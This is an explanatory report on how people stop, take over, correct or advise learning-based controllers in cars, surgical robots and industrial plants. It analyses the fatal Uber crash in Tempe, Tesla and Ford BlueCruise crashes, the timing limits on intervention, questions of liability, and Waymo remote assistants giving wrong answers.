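# Human intervention in learning-based control of cars, medical robots and industrial plants: case studies

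## What it means to intervene in a learning-based controller

A learning-based controller is a system that steers a machine or an industrial process and learned at least part of its behaviour from data or from trial and error. Such controllers drive cars on public roads, run units of chemical plants and, so far mostly in laboratories, move surgical instruments. In many of these settings a person stands by. An intervention is any act by which a person stops, corrects, redirects or advises the controller while it is running. Intervention often works, as when a driver brakes or an operator shuts a valve, but it sometimes fails. In Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, an automated test car killed a pedestrian while a paid driver was behind the wheel. The outcome depends on the controller, the person's job and, to a large extent, the time available.

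### What changes for the person watching

A fixed controller follows a rule an engineer wrote. If a thermostat switches the heating on below 19 degrees and off above 21, anyone who knows the two numbers can predict what it will do and tell when it has broken. A learning-based controller follows a policy, a rule learned in training for choosing an action from what it senses. The policy is typically a very large set of numbers that nobody can read as instructions, so engineers find out what it does mainly by trying it. Trials cover common situations well but rare ones badly, and so does training. In *When Stopping Fails*, Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues (2026) note that the data behind automated cars contain few examples of rare scenes. They worry most about roads where a police officer or a work crew has overruled the usual signals.

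To the driver, the car seems to behave consistently for long stretches and then occasionally does something odd. Mukherjee, Kumar and Cabrera (2026), in *Opportunities and Challenges of Operating Semi-Autonomous Vehicles*, interviewed 17 users of Tesla's Full Self-Driving, which steers and controls speed while the driver supervises. One described crossing intersections about a hundred times. The car behaved identically on 98 of those crossings, and then "out of the blue it does something different." Perry and Ammari (2026), in *Navigating Algorithmic Opacity*, heard similar stories from 16 drivers, 12 of them in Teslas. These drivers had working theories about where the system fails (it cannot see over the crest of a hill, it loses the lane in roadworks) and used them to decide when to be ready, but the theories did not help them predict phantom braking, a sudden slowdown for no visible reason.

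The experienced users interviewed could not say when the next error would come, which matters more for intervention than what causes the errors. Neither set of interviews shows that learning is the cause. Each covers a small group of people recalling their own driving, and a fixed rule fed by a poor camera might also brake for shadows.

A user's experience with a controller also becomes outdated when the manufacturer replaces the policy, which can happen overnight. One Tesla user told Mukherjee and colleagues that after each update "you had to restart each trust again." *Human-Aware Agentic Driving* (2026) adds that a stored driver profile, though accurate on familiar trips, may mislead both car and driver after an update changes what the car can do. In some designs, the intervention itself changes the controller. The speed function in *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function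 Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2026) learned from every driver intervention, including accidental ones, and the affected drivers found it irritating to overwrite what it had wrongly learned.

Automation complacency is when people monitor a system less closely because it rarely fails. It means that a more reliable controller can be harder to supervise. One of the 17 Tesla users admitted falling asleep for a few seconds on the highway.

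### Four ways of stepping in

Interventions differ in how much of the work passes to the person.

| | Car | Operating room | Plant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping | A passenger presses a button that makes a robotaxi pull over | A surgeon hits the emergency stop while a robot mills bone | An operator presses the emergency shutdown button |
| Taking over | A driver grabs the wheel and steers away from a barrier | A surgeon moves the robot aside and finishes the stitches by hand | An operator switches a valve to manual and sets it |
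| Correcting | A driver presses the accelerator to get a hesitating car across a junction, leaving the system on | A surgeon shifts the next stitch by a millimetre and lets the robot go on | An operator changes a temperature target while the controller keeps running |
| Advising or approving | A distant worker confirms that the object in the lane is an empty bag | A surgeon approves the cutting plan before the robot starts | An operator reads a recommended setting and decides whether to enter it |

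Stopping the controller requires the least of a person, who needs to know only that something is wrong. But it helps only where the stopped state is safe, and a half-finished incision is not safe. In a takeover, the person assumes direct control, and so also needs the skill and understanding of the situation to continue the task. To correct the controller, the person has to guess how it will respond to the correction. Approval comes before the action, so the person has to judge a proposal without seeing its effects. Plants do this in an operator approval phase, a trial period in which the controller only recommends settings and an operator decides whether to enter them.

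These categories are hard to separate in practice, most of all in cars. A disengagement is the moment an automated driving function switches off, whether the person or the system caused it. In the accounts that Perry and Ammari collected, some drivers disengaged on purpose and others by flinching. One said that barely touching the brake pedal was enough. In other cases, the system returned control because the lane markings ran out. A raw count of disengagements therefore combines deliberate interventions, accidental ones and system failures.

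Plant engineers use "intervention" more narrowly. *Operator Actions and Interventions In Functional Safety*, an article on plant safety, reserves the term for reactive steps, such as closing a valve after a high-temperature alarm. It also notes that an operator can start an accident by acting wrongly or failing to act.

### Who steps in, and with what behind them

The standard scale for cars comes from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) and runs from Level 0 (no automation) to Level 5 (the system drives everywhere a person could). The cases mostly concern the middle of the scale. At Level 2 the system steers and controls speed, but a driver has to watch the road and respond without waiting for a warning. At Level 3 the system does all the driving within set conditions, and the person has to respond when it issues a request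 to intervene. SAE International compares this to a ringing telephone, which a person can notice without watching it. At Level 4, within a limited area or set of conditions, the system also handles its own failures by reaching a minimal risk condition, a stable and usually stopped state for when the car cannot continue safely.

These levels describe the role that a designer assigns. Under the standard, a driver who ignores the road with cruise control on still has the role of driver. A Level 2 label therefore means that someone is supposed to be watching, whether or not anyone is.

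Companies that test more highly automated cars often employ a safety driver to sit in the car, watch the system and take over when needed. When the driver's seat is empty, a person can help from a distance in one of two ways. In remote assistance, a worker called the remote assistant sends the driverless car information or advice while the car keeps driving itself. The empty bag in the table is one of SAE International's examples of this. In remote driving, a teleoperator steers, brakes and accelerates the car from afar. If the connection drops, a car waiting for advice can keep waiting, but a remotely driven car has lost its driver and needs a fallback of its own.

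Surgical robots are also classified by level of autonomy, and most are at the lowest level. *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots* (Lee, Baker and colleagues, 2024) classified 49 robots that the US Food and Drug Administration cleared from 2015 to 2023. It put 42 at level 1, where the surgeon steers the robot throughout, as with the da Vinci system. Four could carry out preprogrammed actions for a particular task. Three reached level 3, including TSolution One, which generates a plan for the individual patient and mills the bone while the surgeon watches. *Surgery 4.0*, a review from August 2026, places supervised bone milling at level 4 instead, so it is safer to compare robots by what the surgeon's hands are doing than by level number.

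FDA submissions for only two of the 49 robots reported machine learning, and Lee and colleagues found that it was used only for supporting jobs such as camera control and measurement. A surgeon who halted a cleared robot in those years was almost always halting a fixed program.

In an industrial plant, the operator works alongside several layers of control and protection. Basic control loops each hold one quantity, such as temperature, near its target by moving a valve. Supervisory control sets those targets. Alarms alert the control-room operator. Beneath these layers, interlocks act as fixed automatic safeguards that stop or block an action whatever the controller or operator commands. *Determination of Alarm Safety Response Time* (Akintoye and Harrow, 2016) describes the interlocks as independent of the process control system, with their own sensors, logic and valves. A learned controller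 can replace the basic loops or the supervisory layer, as one did on a distillation column at an ENEOS Materials plant in Japan, and leave the interlocks unchanged. The control-room operator is then one of several safeguards, whereas a driver supervising a Level 2 car may well be the last one.

### The time condition

An intervention can prevent harm only if it is complete, effects included, before the harm arrives:

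$$t_{notice} + t_{decide} + t_{act} + t_{effect} < t_{harm}$$

Take an invented car travelling at 50 km/h, or 13.9 metres per second, whose controller has failed to register a van standing 40 metres ahead. Time-to-collision, the gap to an obstacle divided by the speed at which the gap is closing, is 2.9 seconds. Queensland Government's *Stopping distances* assumes that an average driver takes 1.5 seconds to react in an emergency and that a modern car then brakes at about 7 metres per second squared. The car covers 21 metres during the reaction and 14 while braking, and stops with 5 metres to spare. (At 100 km/h the total rises from 35 metres to 98, according to Queensland Government's *Stopping distances on wet and dry roads*.)

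There is a wrinkle in this sum. Braking from 50 km/h takes about 2 seconds, so reaction and braking together last 3.5 seconds, longer than the 2.9 available, and yet the car does not hit the van. The reason is that time-to-collision assumes constant speed, while braking pushes the collision back. For a stationary obstacle, steady braking uses up only half its own duration:

$$t_{notice} + t_{decide} + t_{act} + \frac{v}{2a} < \frac{d}{v}$$

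Here *d* is the gap, *v* the speed and *a* the deceleration. The braking term is 1.0 second, which leaves the driver 1.9 seconds to notice, decide and act. A driver who reacts in 1.5 seconds stops in time. If the same driver first looks at a phone for one second, the car hits the van at about 39 km/h. A supervising driver also has to judge whether the system is about to brake by itself, and waiting to find out uses up part of the 1.9 seconds.

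In a hypothetical plant, a learned controller is overfilling a tank. The level rises 5 centimetres a minute, and the alarm sounds when it is 1 metre below the rim. Dividing the remaining height by the rate of rise gives 20 minutes until the tank overflows. Akintoye and Harrow use this formula for process safety time, the plant engineer's counterpart of time-to-collision. The operator might need 1 minute to notice the alarm, 5 to confirm that the tank is filling and the gauge is not faulty, 2 to decide what to do, and 7 to walk out and close a hand valve. The flow might take 1 more minute to stop. The total is 16 minutes, which leaves 4 to spare, and closing the wrong valve first could use those up. A valve that the operator can close from the control room would cut the total to about 9 minutes.

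*Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites*, British guidance from 2007, allows for the possibility that an operator uses the wrong valve. It calls for a second alarm at a higher fuel level, set on the assumption that the response to the first has failed. This alarm should leave enough time for someone to reach the tank and close a valve by hand.

When to start measuring the time is also a choice. *Process Safety Time*, from EEMUA, an association of industrial equipment users, starts at the failure, whereas Akintoye and Harrow's formula starts at the alarm. The time can run out before any alarm sounds. Akintoye and Harrow describe how, at the Buncefield oil depot in England, a faulty level sensor kept the alarm from sounding, a separate safety switch also failed, and the tank overflowed and exploded.

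Twenty minutes is the low end of the 20 to 30 minutes that Akintoye and Harrow cite as the recommended minimum for a safety alarm. The fuel-storage guidance gives a one-in-ten chance that the operator fails to respond properly with 10 minutes available, and a one-in-a-hundred chance with 40. The same guidance also cites a handbook that puts a single operator's failure rate at one in 10,000, which is a fair reason not to rely on these numbers. They are planning figures, accurate to an order of magnitude at best.

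Akintoye and Harrow simulated three faults in the design of a para-xylene plant. All three left operators far less than 20 minutes to respond, so they concluded that an operator responding to an alarm could not count as an effective safety layer there. In such cases, an interlock has to provide the protection.

### Why the record is lopsided

Successful interventions usually leave less evidence than failed ones, which tend to result in damage, witnesses and an official file. Mukherjee and colleagues interviewed one Tesla user who took control near slowing trucks when the gap seemed to be less than a foot, and another who steered out of a merge after the system had missed the oncoming cars. These episodes came to light because researchers asked, and few drivers report them unprompted. Most of those who spoke to Perry and Ammari had never sent the manufacturer a structured report of a failure,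 and the one who regularly pressed the button that records a snapshot did not know what happened to the recordings.

Professional drivers also hide failures unintentionally. Mukherjee and colleagues cite a study of 26 safety drivers who had learned to brake and take over early to make up for defects they knew about. They also cite Jack Stilgoe, a scholar of technology governance, for the point that such workarounds can conceal design flaws from manufacturers and regulators, so the system looks more reliable than it is.

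Public collections lean toward failures. Tandon and colleagues set out to collect failures, and their table lists eleven reports of automated vehicles that stopped in the wrong place or mishandled an encounter with people. Failures can be recorded even when there is no crash. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report from the US accident investigator, describes a Waymo car in Austin that stopped for a school bus, then drove past it without hitting anyone after a remote assistant wrongly answered "No" to a prompt about the bus's signals. If the assistant had answered "Yes", there would probably be no public record of the exchange.

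Investigation files can show in detail how an intervention failed, but they cannot be used to calculate a failure rate, because nobody has counted the occasions on which someone needed to step in. The files omit successful interventions, but they also omit harmless lapses, such as a driver dozing off on the highway without crashing. The missing successes therefore do not establish that people do better than the files suggest. A takeover followed by no crash also does not prove that the driver prevented one, since the system might have braked a moment later.

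Industrial plants come closest to having a count of both successful and failed interventions. The fuel-storage guidance recommends that sites keep records of every high-level alarm, automatic trip and safety-system override for at least a year. Those records would cover both, but they belong to the operating companies.

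## Crash investigations of drivers who were expected to take over

The investigation of the Tempe crash produced the fullest public record of a failed takeover. On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV fitted with Uber's experimental driving system was following a test route at 72 km/h (45 mph), with a safety driver behind the wheel. It hit and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk. Uber gave investigators the system's data and video of the safety driver's face. The timeline below comes from the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

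### Tempe, second by second

| Seconds before impact | Driving system | Safety driver |
|---|---|---|
| 6.0 | | Looks down towards the centre console |
| 5.6 | Radar detects the pedestrian and labels her a vehicle, off the car's path | |
| 5.2 | Lidar (laser ranging) labels her an unknown object, standing still | |
| 4.2 | Vehicle, standing still | |
| 3.9 | Vehicle, travelling along the next lane | |
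| 3.8 to 2.7 | Label alternates between vehicle and unknown object | |
| 2.6 | Bicycle, standing still | |
| 2.5 | Bicycle, travelling along the next lane | |
| 1.5 | Unknown object, partly in the car's lane; system plans to steer around it | |
| 1.2 | Bicycle, fully in the car's path; a one-second hold on braking begins | |
| 1.0 | | Looks up (approximate time) |
| 0.2 | Hold ends; an alert sounds and a gentle slowdown is due to start | |
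| 0.02 | | Turns the wheel, which switches the system off |
| 0.7 after impact | | Brakes |

The sensors detected the pedestrian 107 metres away and tracked her until the crash, but the software never predicted her path correctly. It labelled each object, then predicted the object's path from its past positions and the typical goal for that label (a vehicle in a lane follows the lane). Whenever the label changed, the software discarded the past positions. After each change, it therefore treated her as a stationary object that had just appeared, although she was walking steadily across the car's path. The software also never assigned the goal of crossing the road to people away from a crosswalk. It could still have predicted the crossing from her movement if it had consistently labelled her a pedestrian, but it never gave her that label.

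Developers typically use machine learning to label objects, and a label that keeps changing is an ordinary error in such systems. Rules that Uber's engineers had written made this error so harmful.

Another such rule governed emergencies, which Uber defined as situations that required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or braking that built up faster than 5 metres per second cubed. In an emergency, the software held off braking for one second to check that the hazard was real and to give the safety driver time to take over. Uber was worried that false alarms would make the car brake hard unnecessarily. The car sounded no alert when the delay began. If it could no longer avoid the crash within its braking limits when the second was up, it sounded an alert and slowed gently, rather than braking hard to reduce the impact.

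The limit on how fast braking could build up also mattered, though the delay gets most of the attention. At 5 metres per second cubed, the brakes take 1.4 seconds to reach the permitted maximum, and the car had 1.2 seconds left before impact. By a rough calculation from the recorded speeds, if the car had started braking at once within those limits, it would still have hit the pedestrian at 50 to 55 km/h, instead of 63. Uber later removed the delay and quadrupled the build-up limit, though by then it was testing at no more than 40 km/h.

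### Whether an attentive driver could have stopped

Nothing blocked the safety driver's view from 5.6 seconds before impact. The NTSB starts the clock later, at 3.9 seconds, because until then the car was on a curve, where drivers tend to look along their own lane. At that point it was 74 metres from the impact site, moving at 20.0 metres per second. Tempe police found that the car could brake there at an average of 0.92 g, or 9.0 metres per second squared. Putting these numbers into the time condition for a stationary obstacle gives the time available before braking has to start:

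$$t_{notice} + t_{decide} + t_{act} < \frac{74}{20.0} - \frac{20.0}{2 \times 9.0} = 3.7 - 1.1 = 2.6 \text{ seconds}$$

A driver who reacts in 1.5 seconds, the emergency reaction time used earlier, stops about 22 metres short. The NTSB sets a stricter limit of 1.9 seconds for the driver to react, apparently because it subtracts the whole braking time rather than half. An attentive driver could have stopped in time by either calculation.

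This assumes that a person could have seen her in the dark. She becomes visible on the dashboard video only about 2 seconds before impact. If a driver could have seen her no sooner, one who reacted in 1.5 seconds would still have hit her at about 50 km/h. The case against the safety driver therefore depends heavily on how accurate the video is. Investigators who went to the site at the same hour found the visibility considerably better than the video suggests. A police officer drove the same car towards a colleague who wore dark clothes and had a bicycle, and reported seeing the colleague from 194 metres away. The officer was driving at 8 km/h and knew what to look for, so 194 metres is a generous estimate of how far away a driver could have seen her, but 74 metres is well under half that distance.

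Uber expected its safety drivers to step in only when a collision was imminent, not because the system had mislabelled something. Reacting takes the driver 1.5 of the 2.6 seconds available, which leaves 1.1 seconds to judge whether the car will brake by itself.

The actual safety driver looked up when the car was roughly 18 metres from the point of impact. The car needed about 20 metres to stop, so she would have hit the pedestrian even if she had braked instantly, though at a much lower speed.

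### The safeguards Uber had removed

The Volvo had automatic emergency braking that could detect pedestrians. Uber disabled it whenever the experimental system was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes were not designed to prioritise between two commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the pedestrian's walk with the factory braking on. The car avoided her in 17 of them, because slowing down gave her time to get clear, and in the other three it hit her at less than 16 km/h. Volvo was testing its own product and assumed perfect sensors, but Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing centre, drove a real car at a moving dummy on a closed course, and it also either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly. When Uber resumed testing nine months after the crash, it had changed its radar frequency and kept the factory braking on.

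Uber had also reduced the crew of each test car from two people to one. Until autumn 2017, a second employee rode in the car and logged unusual events on a laptop. A tablet made the logging simpler, so Uber gave both jobs to the driver and could put more cars on the road. The driver's job now required looking away from the road from time to time.

On the night of the crash, the safety driver was looking down at the bottom of the console for 34 percent of the time the car was moving. On an earlier lap, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break on the same stretch of road. Her phone was out of the camera's view, but records from a video service show that her account was streaming a television show throughout the trip. She told investigators that she had been using the tablet, but its log shows that she had not. Uber could have caught this earlier by reviewing cabin video. Between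 April 2017 and February 2018, it identified 18 safety drivers this way who had broken the phone rule, and it dismissed nine of them. But it rarely checked the video, and usually did so after someone had reported a problem. The NTSB found no sign that anyone had reviewed this driver's video.

The NTSB named the safety driver's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It called her long distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency". The contributing factors it listed included Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of safety drivers and lack of measures against automation complacency.

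### Owners using driver assistance

Private owners using a Level 2 system have the same monitoring task, but without training or pay, and usually at higher speeds. Five days after the Tempe crash, in Mountain View, California, a Tesla on Autopilot, the company's older Level 2 system, left its lane and sped up towards the barrier at a highway split. The barrier had been in plain view, but the car only began moving towards it about seven seconds before the crash. The driver neither braked nor steered, and the car detected no hands on the wheel for the final six seconds. The NTSB concluded that a game on his phone had probably distracted him.

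In March 2019, in Delray Beach, Florida, a driver switched on Autopilot about ten seconds before his Tesla ran under a truck crossing the highway. The car detected no hands on the wheel for almost eight of those seconds, and the driver did not brake. The truck driver had failed to yield, so an attentive driver would have had less warning than with a stationary obstacle. Still, a very similar Florida crash in 2016 suggests that drivers can have time to react. NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, calculated that the truck in that crash should have been visible for at least seven seconds.

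Those Teslas checked the driver's attention through the steering wheel, a method that the NTSB's *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations* calls inadequate. Ford's BlueCruise instead monitors the driver's eyes with a camera and allows hands-free driving on approved highways. The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) covers two crashes in 2024, eight days apart, in which Fords using BlueCruise hit stationary cars at night.

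In San Antonio, Texas, the Ford was travelling at 120 km/h on a straight, lit highway when it approached a Honda stopped in its lane. The Ford's driver had a clear view of the Honda for about 12 seconds. With ordinary braking of 7 metres per second squared, he had 9.5 seconds to notice, decide and act. He would have needed part of that time to work out that the Honda was not moving, which is hard to judge at a distance on a nearly empty road. He was mostly reading directions to a charging station on the car's screen. BlueCruise warned him to look at the road 29 seconds before the crash and again 8 seconds before. In the last 5 seconds he glanced up three times, for a total of 0.4 seconds according to one passage of the report and about 1 second according to another. He did not brake or steer.

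In Philadelphia, the Ford was travelling at about 115 km/h in a roadworks zone with a 72 km/h limit, and the stopped cars were in view for about 5 seconds at most. Another car had just swerved out of the lane ahead and may have hidden the stopped cars for part of that time. Allowing for the distance needed to brake, the driver had at most 2.8 seconds to react. At the speed limit, she would have had up to 6.5 seconds. The NTSB estimated her blood alcohol at roughly twice the legal limit, and a camera image shows her holding what looks like a phone in front of her. She did not brake or steer either.

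The camera did little to help in either crash. BlueCruise issues a warning after the driver looks away for 5 seconds, but a 0.2-second glance at the road resets the count. In San Antonio, the system rated the driver as attentive throughout the last 5 seconds, with medium to high confidence. In Philadelphia, it recorded the driver's eyes as pointing forward because it could not distinguish looking at the road from looking at a phone held up in front of the road.

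The drivers were also the main protection against this kind of hazard, probably without knowing it. Above 105 km/h, Ford's cruise control does not slow for a vehicle that its sensors have never detected moving. Ford designed it this way so that cars would not brake for signs and bridges. The owner's manual contains general warnings about the system's limits but does not mention this one. Automatic emergency braking was still available in principle, but Ford told investigators that it would not expect current systems to react to a stationary car at such speeds in the dark. In a public response carried by KTVZ, Ford said the NTSB had found "no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise." That is consistent with the facts above, since the system worked as Ford had designed it.

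A late manoeuvre was possible before both crashes, because other drivers had avoided the same stopped cars moments earlier. In San Antonio, one changed lanes quickly and got past. In Philadelphia, one swerved around the cars but lost control and hit the roadside barriers.

### NHTSA's inquiries into Tesla

NHTSA looks for defects across a whole fleet, so it can compare crashes. Its inquiry into Autopilot began with Teslas that hit parked emergency vehicles. In an early account, Fortune (2022) reported that in crashes with video, drivers should have seen those vehicles an average of eight seconds before impact. Many had their hands on the wheel, as Tesla required, but did nothing. Autopilot disengaged less than a second before impact on average, far too late for the driver to take over.

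When NHTSA closed its inquiry into Tesla's Autopilot in April 2024, it had counted 467 crashes and 14 deaths. For 109 of the crashes, it had enough data to estimate when an attentive driver would first have seen the hazard. It estimated that the hazard was visible for five seconds or more in 59 of these, including 19 in which it was visible for over ten seconds. A driver who sees a hazard five seconds ahead at 100 km/h has 3.0 seconds to react before having to brake, so an attentive driver would probably have had time in roughly half of the 109 crashes. In the other 50, even an attentive driver might have reacted too late. NHTSA concluded that Autopilot's design had not done enough to keep drivers engaged before December 2023, when Tesla carried out a recall through a software update that added warnings.

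The main open question about supervised Full Self-Driving is how it copes when its cameras' visibility is reduced. NHTSA opened an inquiry into this in October 2024 and upgraded it in March 2026 to an engineering analysis covering about 3.2 million cars (NHTSA, 2026). It suspects that the system fails to detect when the cameras' view has deteriorated and therefore does not warn the driver properly. The inquiry covers nine crashes, one of them fatal. Tesla has developed an update, but according to CBT News it might have prevented only three of the nine.

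A driver who sees fog or glare through the windscreen cannot tell how badly it affects the cameras. Without a warning, the driver has to work this out from the car's behaviour, when poor visibility has already shortened the time to react.

An engineering analysis is usually the last stage before NHTSA either closes a case or presses for a recall. Electrek says this stage usually takes up to 18 months, which would mean a decision by about September 2027. It also reports two other concurrent inquiries, one into 58 incidents of traffic violations such as running red lights, and one into how Tesla reports crashes.

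A crash in June 2026 shows the value of waiting for the data. A Tesla Model 3 ran into a house in Katy, Texas, and killed a 76-year-old woman. Three days later, The Straits Times' *Tesla crash under investigation in US* (2026) described the car as reportedly using driver assistance. In July, federal investigators said the driver had pressed the accelerator all the way down, according to Associated Press' *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash* (2026). This intervention overrode Full Self-Driving. Pedal data cannot show whether the driver pressed the accelerator by mistake, in panic or for some other reason.

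### Who is responsible when the driver does not take over

The NTSB determines the probable cause of a crash but does not assign blame, and US law keeps its reports out of damages suits. Courts decide legal responsibility separately, and so far they have placed it mostly, though not entirely, on the driver.

In the Tempe case, prosecutors found no basis in 2019 for criminal charges against Uber. In 2020 a grand jury charged the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation. Prosecutors in Philadelphia charged the Ford driver with homicide while driving under the influence, and Newsday reported in March 2026 that the case had no trial date.

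The argument for holding Vasquez responsible is that watching the road was her job, and both Uber's rules and Arizona law prohibited her from watching a screen. Uber had trained her to expect people crossing outside crosswalks, and safety drivers routinely encountered them. She had enough time to stop. She also chose to stream a television show, which is harder to excuse than unintentionally losing concentration.

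The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish named the opposing view in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that in automated systems, the nearest human can similarly absorb the blame despite having had little control over how the system behaved, and that this protects the technology and the company behind it. Applied to Tempe, the argument is that Uber gave one person a monotonous task that vigilance experiments show people do badly, removed her colleague, and disabled the car's factory-installed automatic braking.

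The two sides partly answer different questions. One is whether this driver could have prevented this death, and she could have. The other is whether a company that gives hundreds of people that job should expect some of them to stop watching the road. Uber had direct evidence that some would, because it had already caught 18 drivers with phones. A driver is still responsible for a predictable failure, but the company should also plan for it. The Tempe crash is a rather poor test of Elish's argument because the distraction was so blatant. The San Antonio crash is a better test because that driver was reading the car's navigation screen while its monitor classified him as attentive, and the manual had not told him that the cruise control would not respond to a stationary car.

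Civil courts can divide responsibility, which criminal courts mostly cannot. In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami divided it between a driver and Tesla in *Benavides v. Tesla*. In 2019, a Tesla on Autopilot had driven through a junction in Key Largo, Florida, and hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring Dillon Angulo. The driver had dropped his phone and was reaching for it while his foot was on the accelerator. Tesla argued that he alone was responsible, since pressing the pedal overrode the cruise control. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla had oversold Autopilot and let people use it on roads it was not designed for. The jury assigned 67 percent of the responsibility to the driver and 33 percent to Tesla. It ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages, and Tesla said it would appeal.

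A jury can find that a driver badly failed a clear duty and still hold the manufacturer partly liable for how it designed and sold the system. A single verdict does not settle how to divide liability between drivers and manufacturers, and a jury could well have divided it differently if the driver or the on-screen warning had been different.

### What investigators can and cannot establish

A good investigation can establish the chain of causes in a single crash and check people's accounts against the evidence, as investigators did with the tablet log in Tempe. It can also test alternatives, such as leaving the factory brake on. This depends on what the car recorded. In San Antonio, the unit that should have stored the forward camera images saved nothing about the crash, possibly because it lost power. No US rule required it to save that data. Ford learned of the crash two weeks later, when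 the driver posted about it on an owners' forum.

Collections of crash data have similar gaps. Senator Markey's office warned that Tesla receives no data from some crashes, reportedly including several fatal ones, so its figures may undercount the worst cases. Public access is also limited, and Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, had to work with partly redacted federal records.

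Even complete crash records would not show how often drivers take over successfully. NHTSA found 59 crashes in which the hazard was visible for five seconds or more. Drivers would have failed to avoid a crash about 6 percent of the time if they met 1,000 such hazards, but about 0.06 percent of the time if they met 100,000. Only records of trips that ended without a crash can narrow that range.

The records of the Tempe investigation include one successful takeover. About 19 minutes before the crash, Uber's system sounded an alert that it was switching off, and three seconds later the safety driver had control. She logged the event on the tablet and turned the system back on. Investigators found this takeover because they were examining the rest of the trip.

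## Remote workers who advise or drive robotaxis

A robotaxi with an empty driver's seat has nobody on board who can take over. If it gets stuck, a remote worker helps from an office that may be in another state or country. The worker usually learns of the problem only when the car sends a question. This arrangement avoids what went wrong in Tempe and San Antonio, because nobody has to watch an uneventful road for hours. But the worker sees the scene only through cameras, has seconds to make sense of it, and may have other cars waiting.

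### How a request works

Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) gives the example of a construction site where the cones stand in an unusual pattern. The car slows or stops, and its software sends a question about which lane the cones close. Waymo's system passes the question to a free worker with the right certification. The worker sees live video from the car's exterior cameras next to a 3D picture of what its sensors have detected, and can rewind the video to see what led to the scene. Depending on the question, the worker may answer with a yes or a no, a lane to use or, in the hardest cases, a path for the car to consider. The car's software compares the answer with what the sensors detect at that moment, and then follows it, delays it or discards it.

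Other companies work in much the same way. US Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies about their remote workers, and all seven replied by letter. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, wrote that a truck acts on a suggestion only if it can find a safe way to do so. Motional wrote that its car usually sends its own plan with the request for help, and the worker approves or replaces it.

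Nobody at Waymo monitors individual cars for mistakes. Remote workers help when a car's software detects that it may be wrong and sends them a question. If the software misreads a scene with high confidence, it sends no question, and no worker gets the chance to correct the error.

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that, as of 17 February 2026, the company had about 70 remote workers on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars. That is about one worker for every 43 cars, though the cars are not all on the road at once. About half of the workers were in the Philippines. A specialised team in the United States handled collisions and dealt with the police. The median one-way delay between car and worker was 150 milliseconds for the US offices and 250 for those abroad.

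Most of the wait comes from the person rather than the network. In its letter to Markey, Waymo said the average time between question and answer was "a matter of seconds", but did not say how many. It added that in the vast majority of cases the software resolves its own question before the worker replies. Waymo does not use these requests to avoid collisions, because the car has to do that by itself. Under the time condition, a car standing at a row of cones has plenty of time, so getting the right answer matters most.

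### Two wrong answers

At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus heading west on East Oltorf Street in Austin, Texas, stopped in the right-hand lane to pick up children. Its red lights were flashing and its two stop arms (hinged stop signs) were out. The street has two through-lanes in each direction and no central divider, so Texas law also required oncoming traffic to stop.

An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop, according to the NTSB. Three cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo's software sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" While it waited, another car went by in the lane to its right. A worker in Novi, Michigan, then answered "No". The Waymo drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out, and the car behind it did the same. None of the six vehicles that passed the bus hit anyone.

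The Waymo had done better than the human drivers around it until the remote worker's answer arrived. Without that answer, it might have stayed where it was until the bus moved off, but the software might also have made the wrong decision on its own.

The NTSB's account, released on 3 March 2026, is preliminary. The agency was still determining the probable cause and had not explained what the worker saw on the screen or why the worker answered "No". It was also investigating similar incidents that the Austin school district had reported since the start of the school year, including one with a bus on a special-needs route two days after the East Oltorf Street incident. NHTSA had opened its own inquiry in October 2025, and in December, a month before the East Oltorf Street incident, Waymo had notified it of a recall to update the software of 3,067 cars.

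*Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office on the companies' letters, suggests two explanations. The worker may not have had a US driving licence, or a slow connection may have delivered outdated video. Neither fits the facts very well. Waymo's workers with foreign licences are overseas, and this one was in Michigan. The car was also standing still in front of a bus whose stop arms stayed out, so a delay of a fraction of a second should have made little difference.

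A Waymo worker had made a comparable mistake two years earlier. In January 2024, a Waymo was waiting at a red light in San Francisco, at an intersection with construction work. Citing Waymo, Brad Templeton reports in *Waymo Runs A Red Light And The Difference Between Humans And Robots* that a remote worker missed the red light and told the car to go. The car entered the intersection, detected a moped crossing its path and braked. The rider braked too, fell on the wet road and slid to a stop in front of the stationary car without touching it. Waymo reported no injuries. Afterwards, Waymo kept its cars away from the intersection for a while, remapped it and gave its remote workers more training.

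In its crash report to NHTSA, Waymo wrote only that the car "started to proceed forward while facing a red traffic light" and did not mention the remote worker. The tracking site Platform Aeronaut has republished the report as *Report 30270-6981* (2024). Waymo filed it only because its passenger had said the moped might be damaged.

All seven companies told Markey that their cars would ignore dangerous advice. In San Francisco, the car entered on red as the worker had instructed and abandoned the instruction only when a moped approached. In Austin, where nothing was in its way, the car followed the worker's wrong answer to the end. A likely reason is that the sensors can detect an obstacle whatever the worker says, but a question about a signal goes to the worker because the software cannot reliably interpret it, so the software has little basis for overruling the reply. This is an inference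 from two cases, as Waymo has not published how its software weighs a worker's answer.

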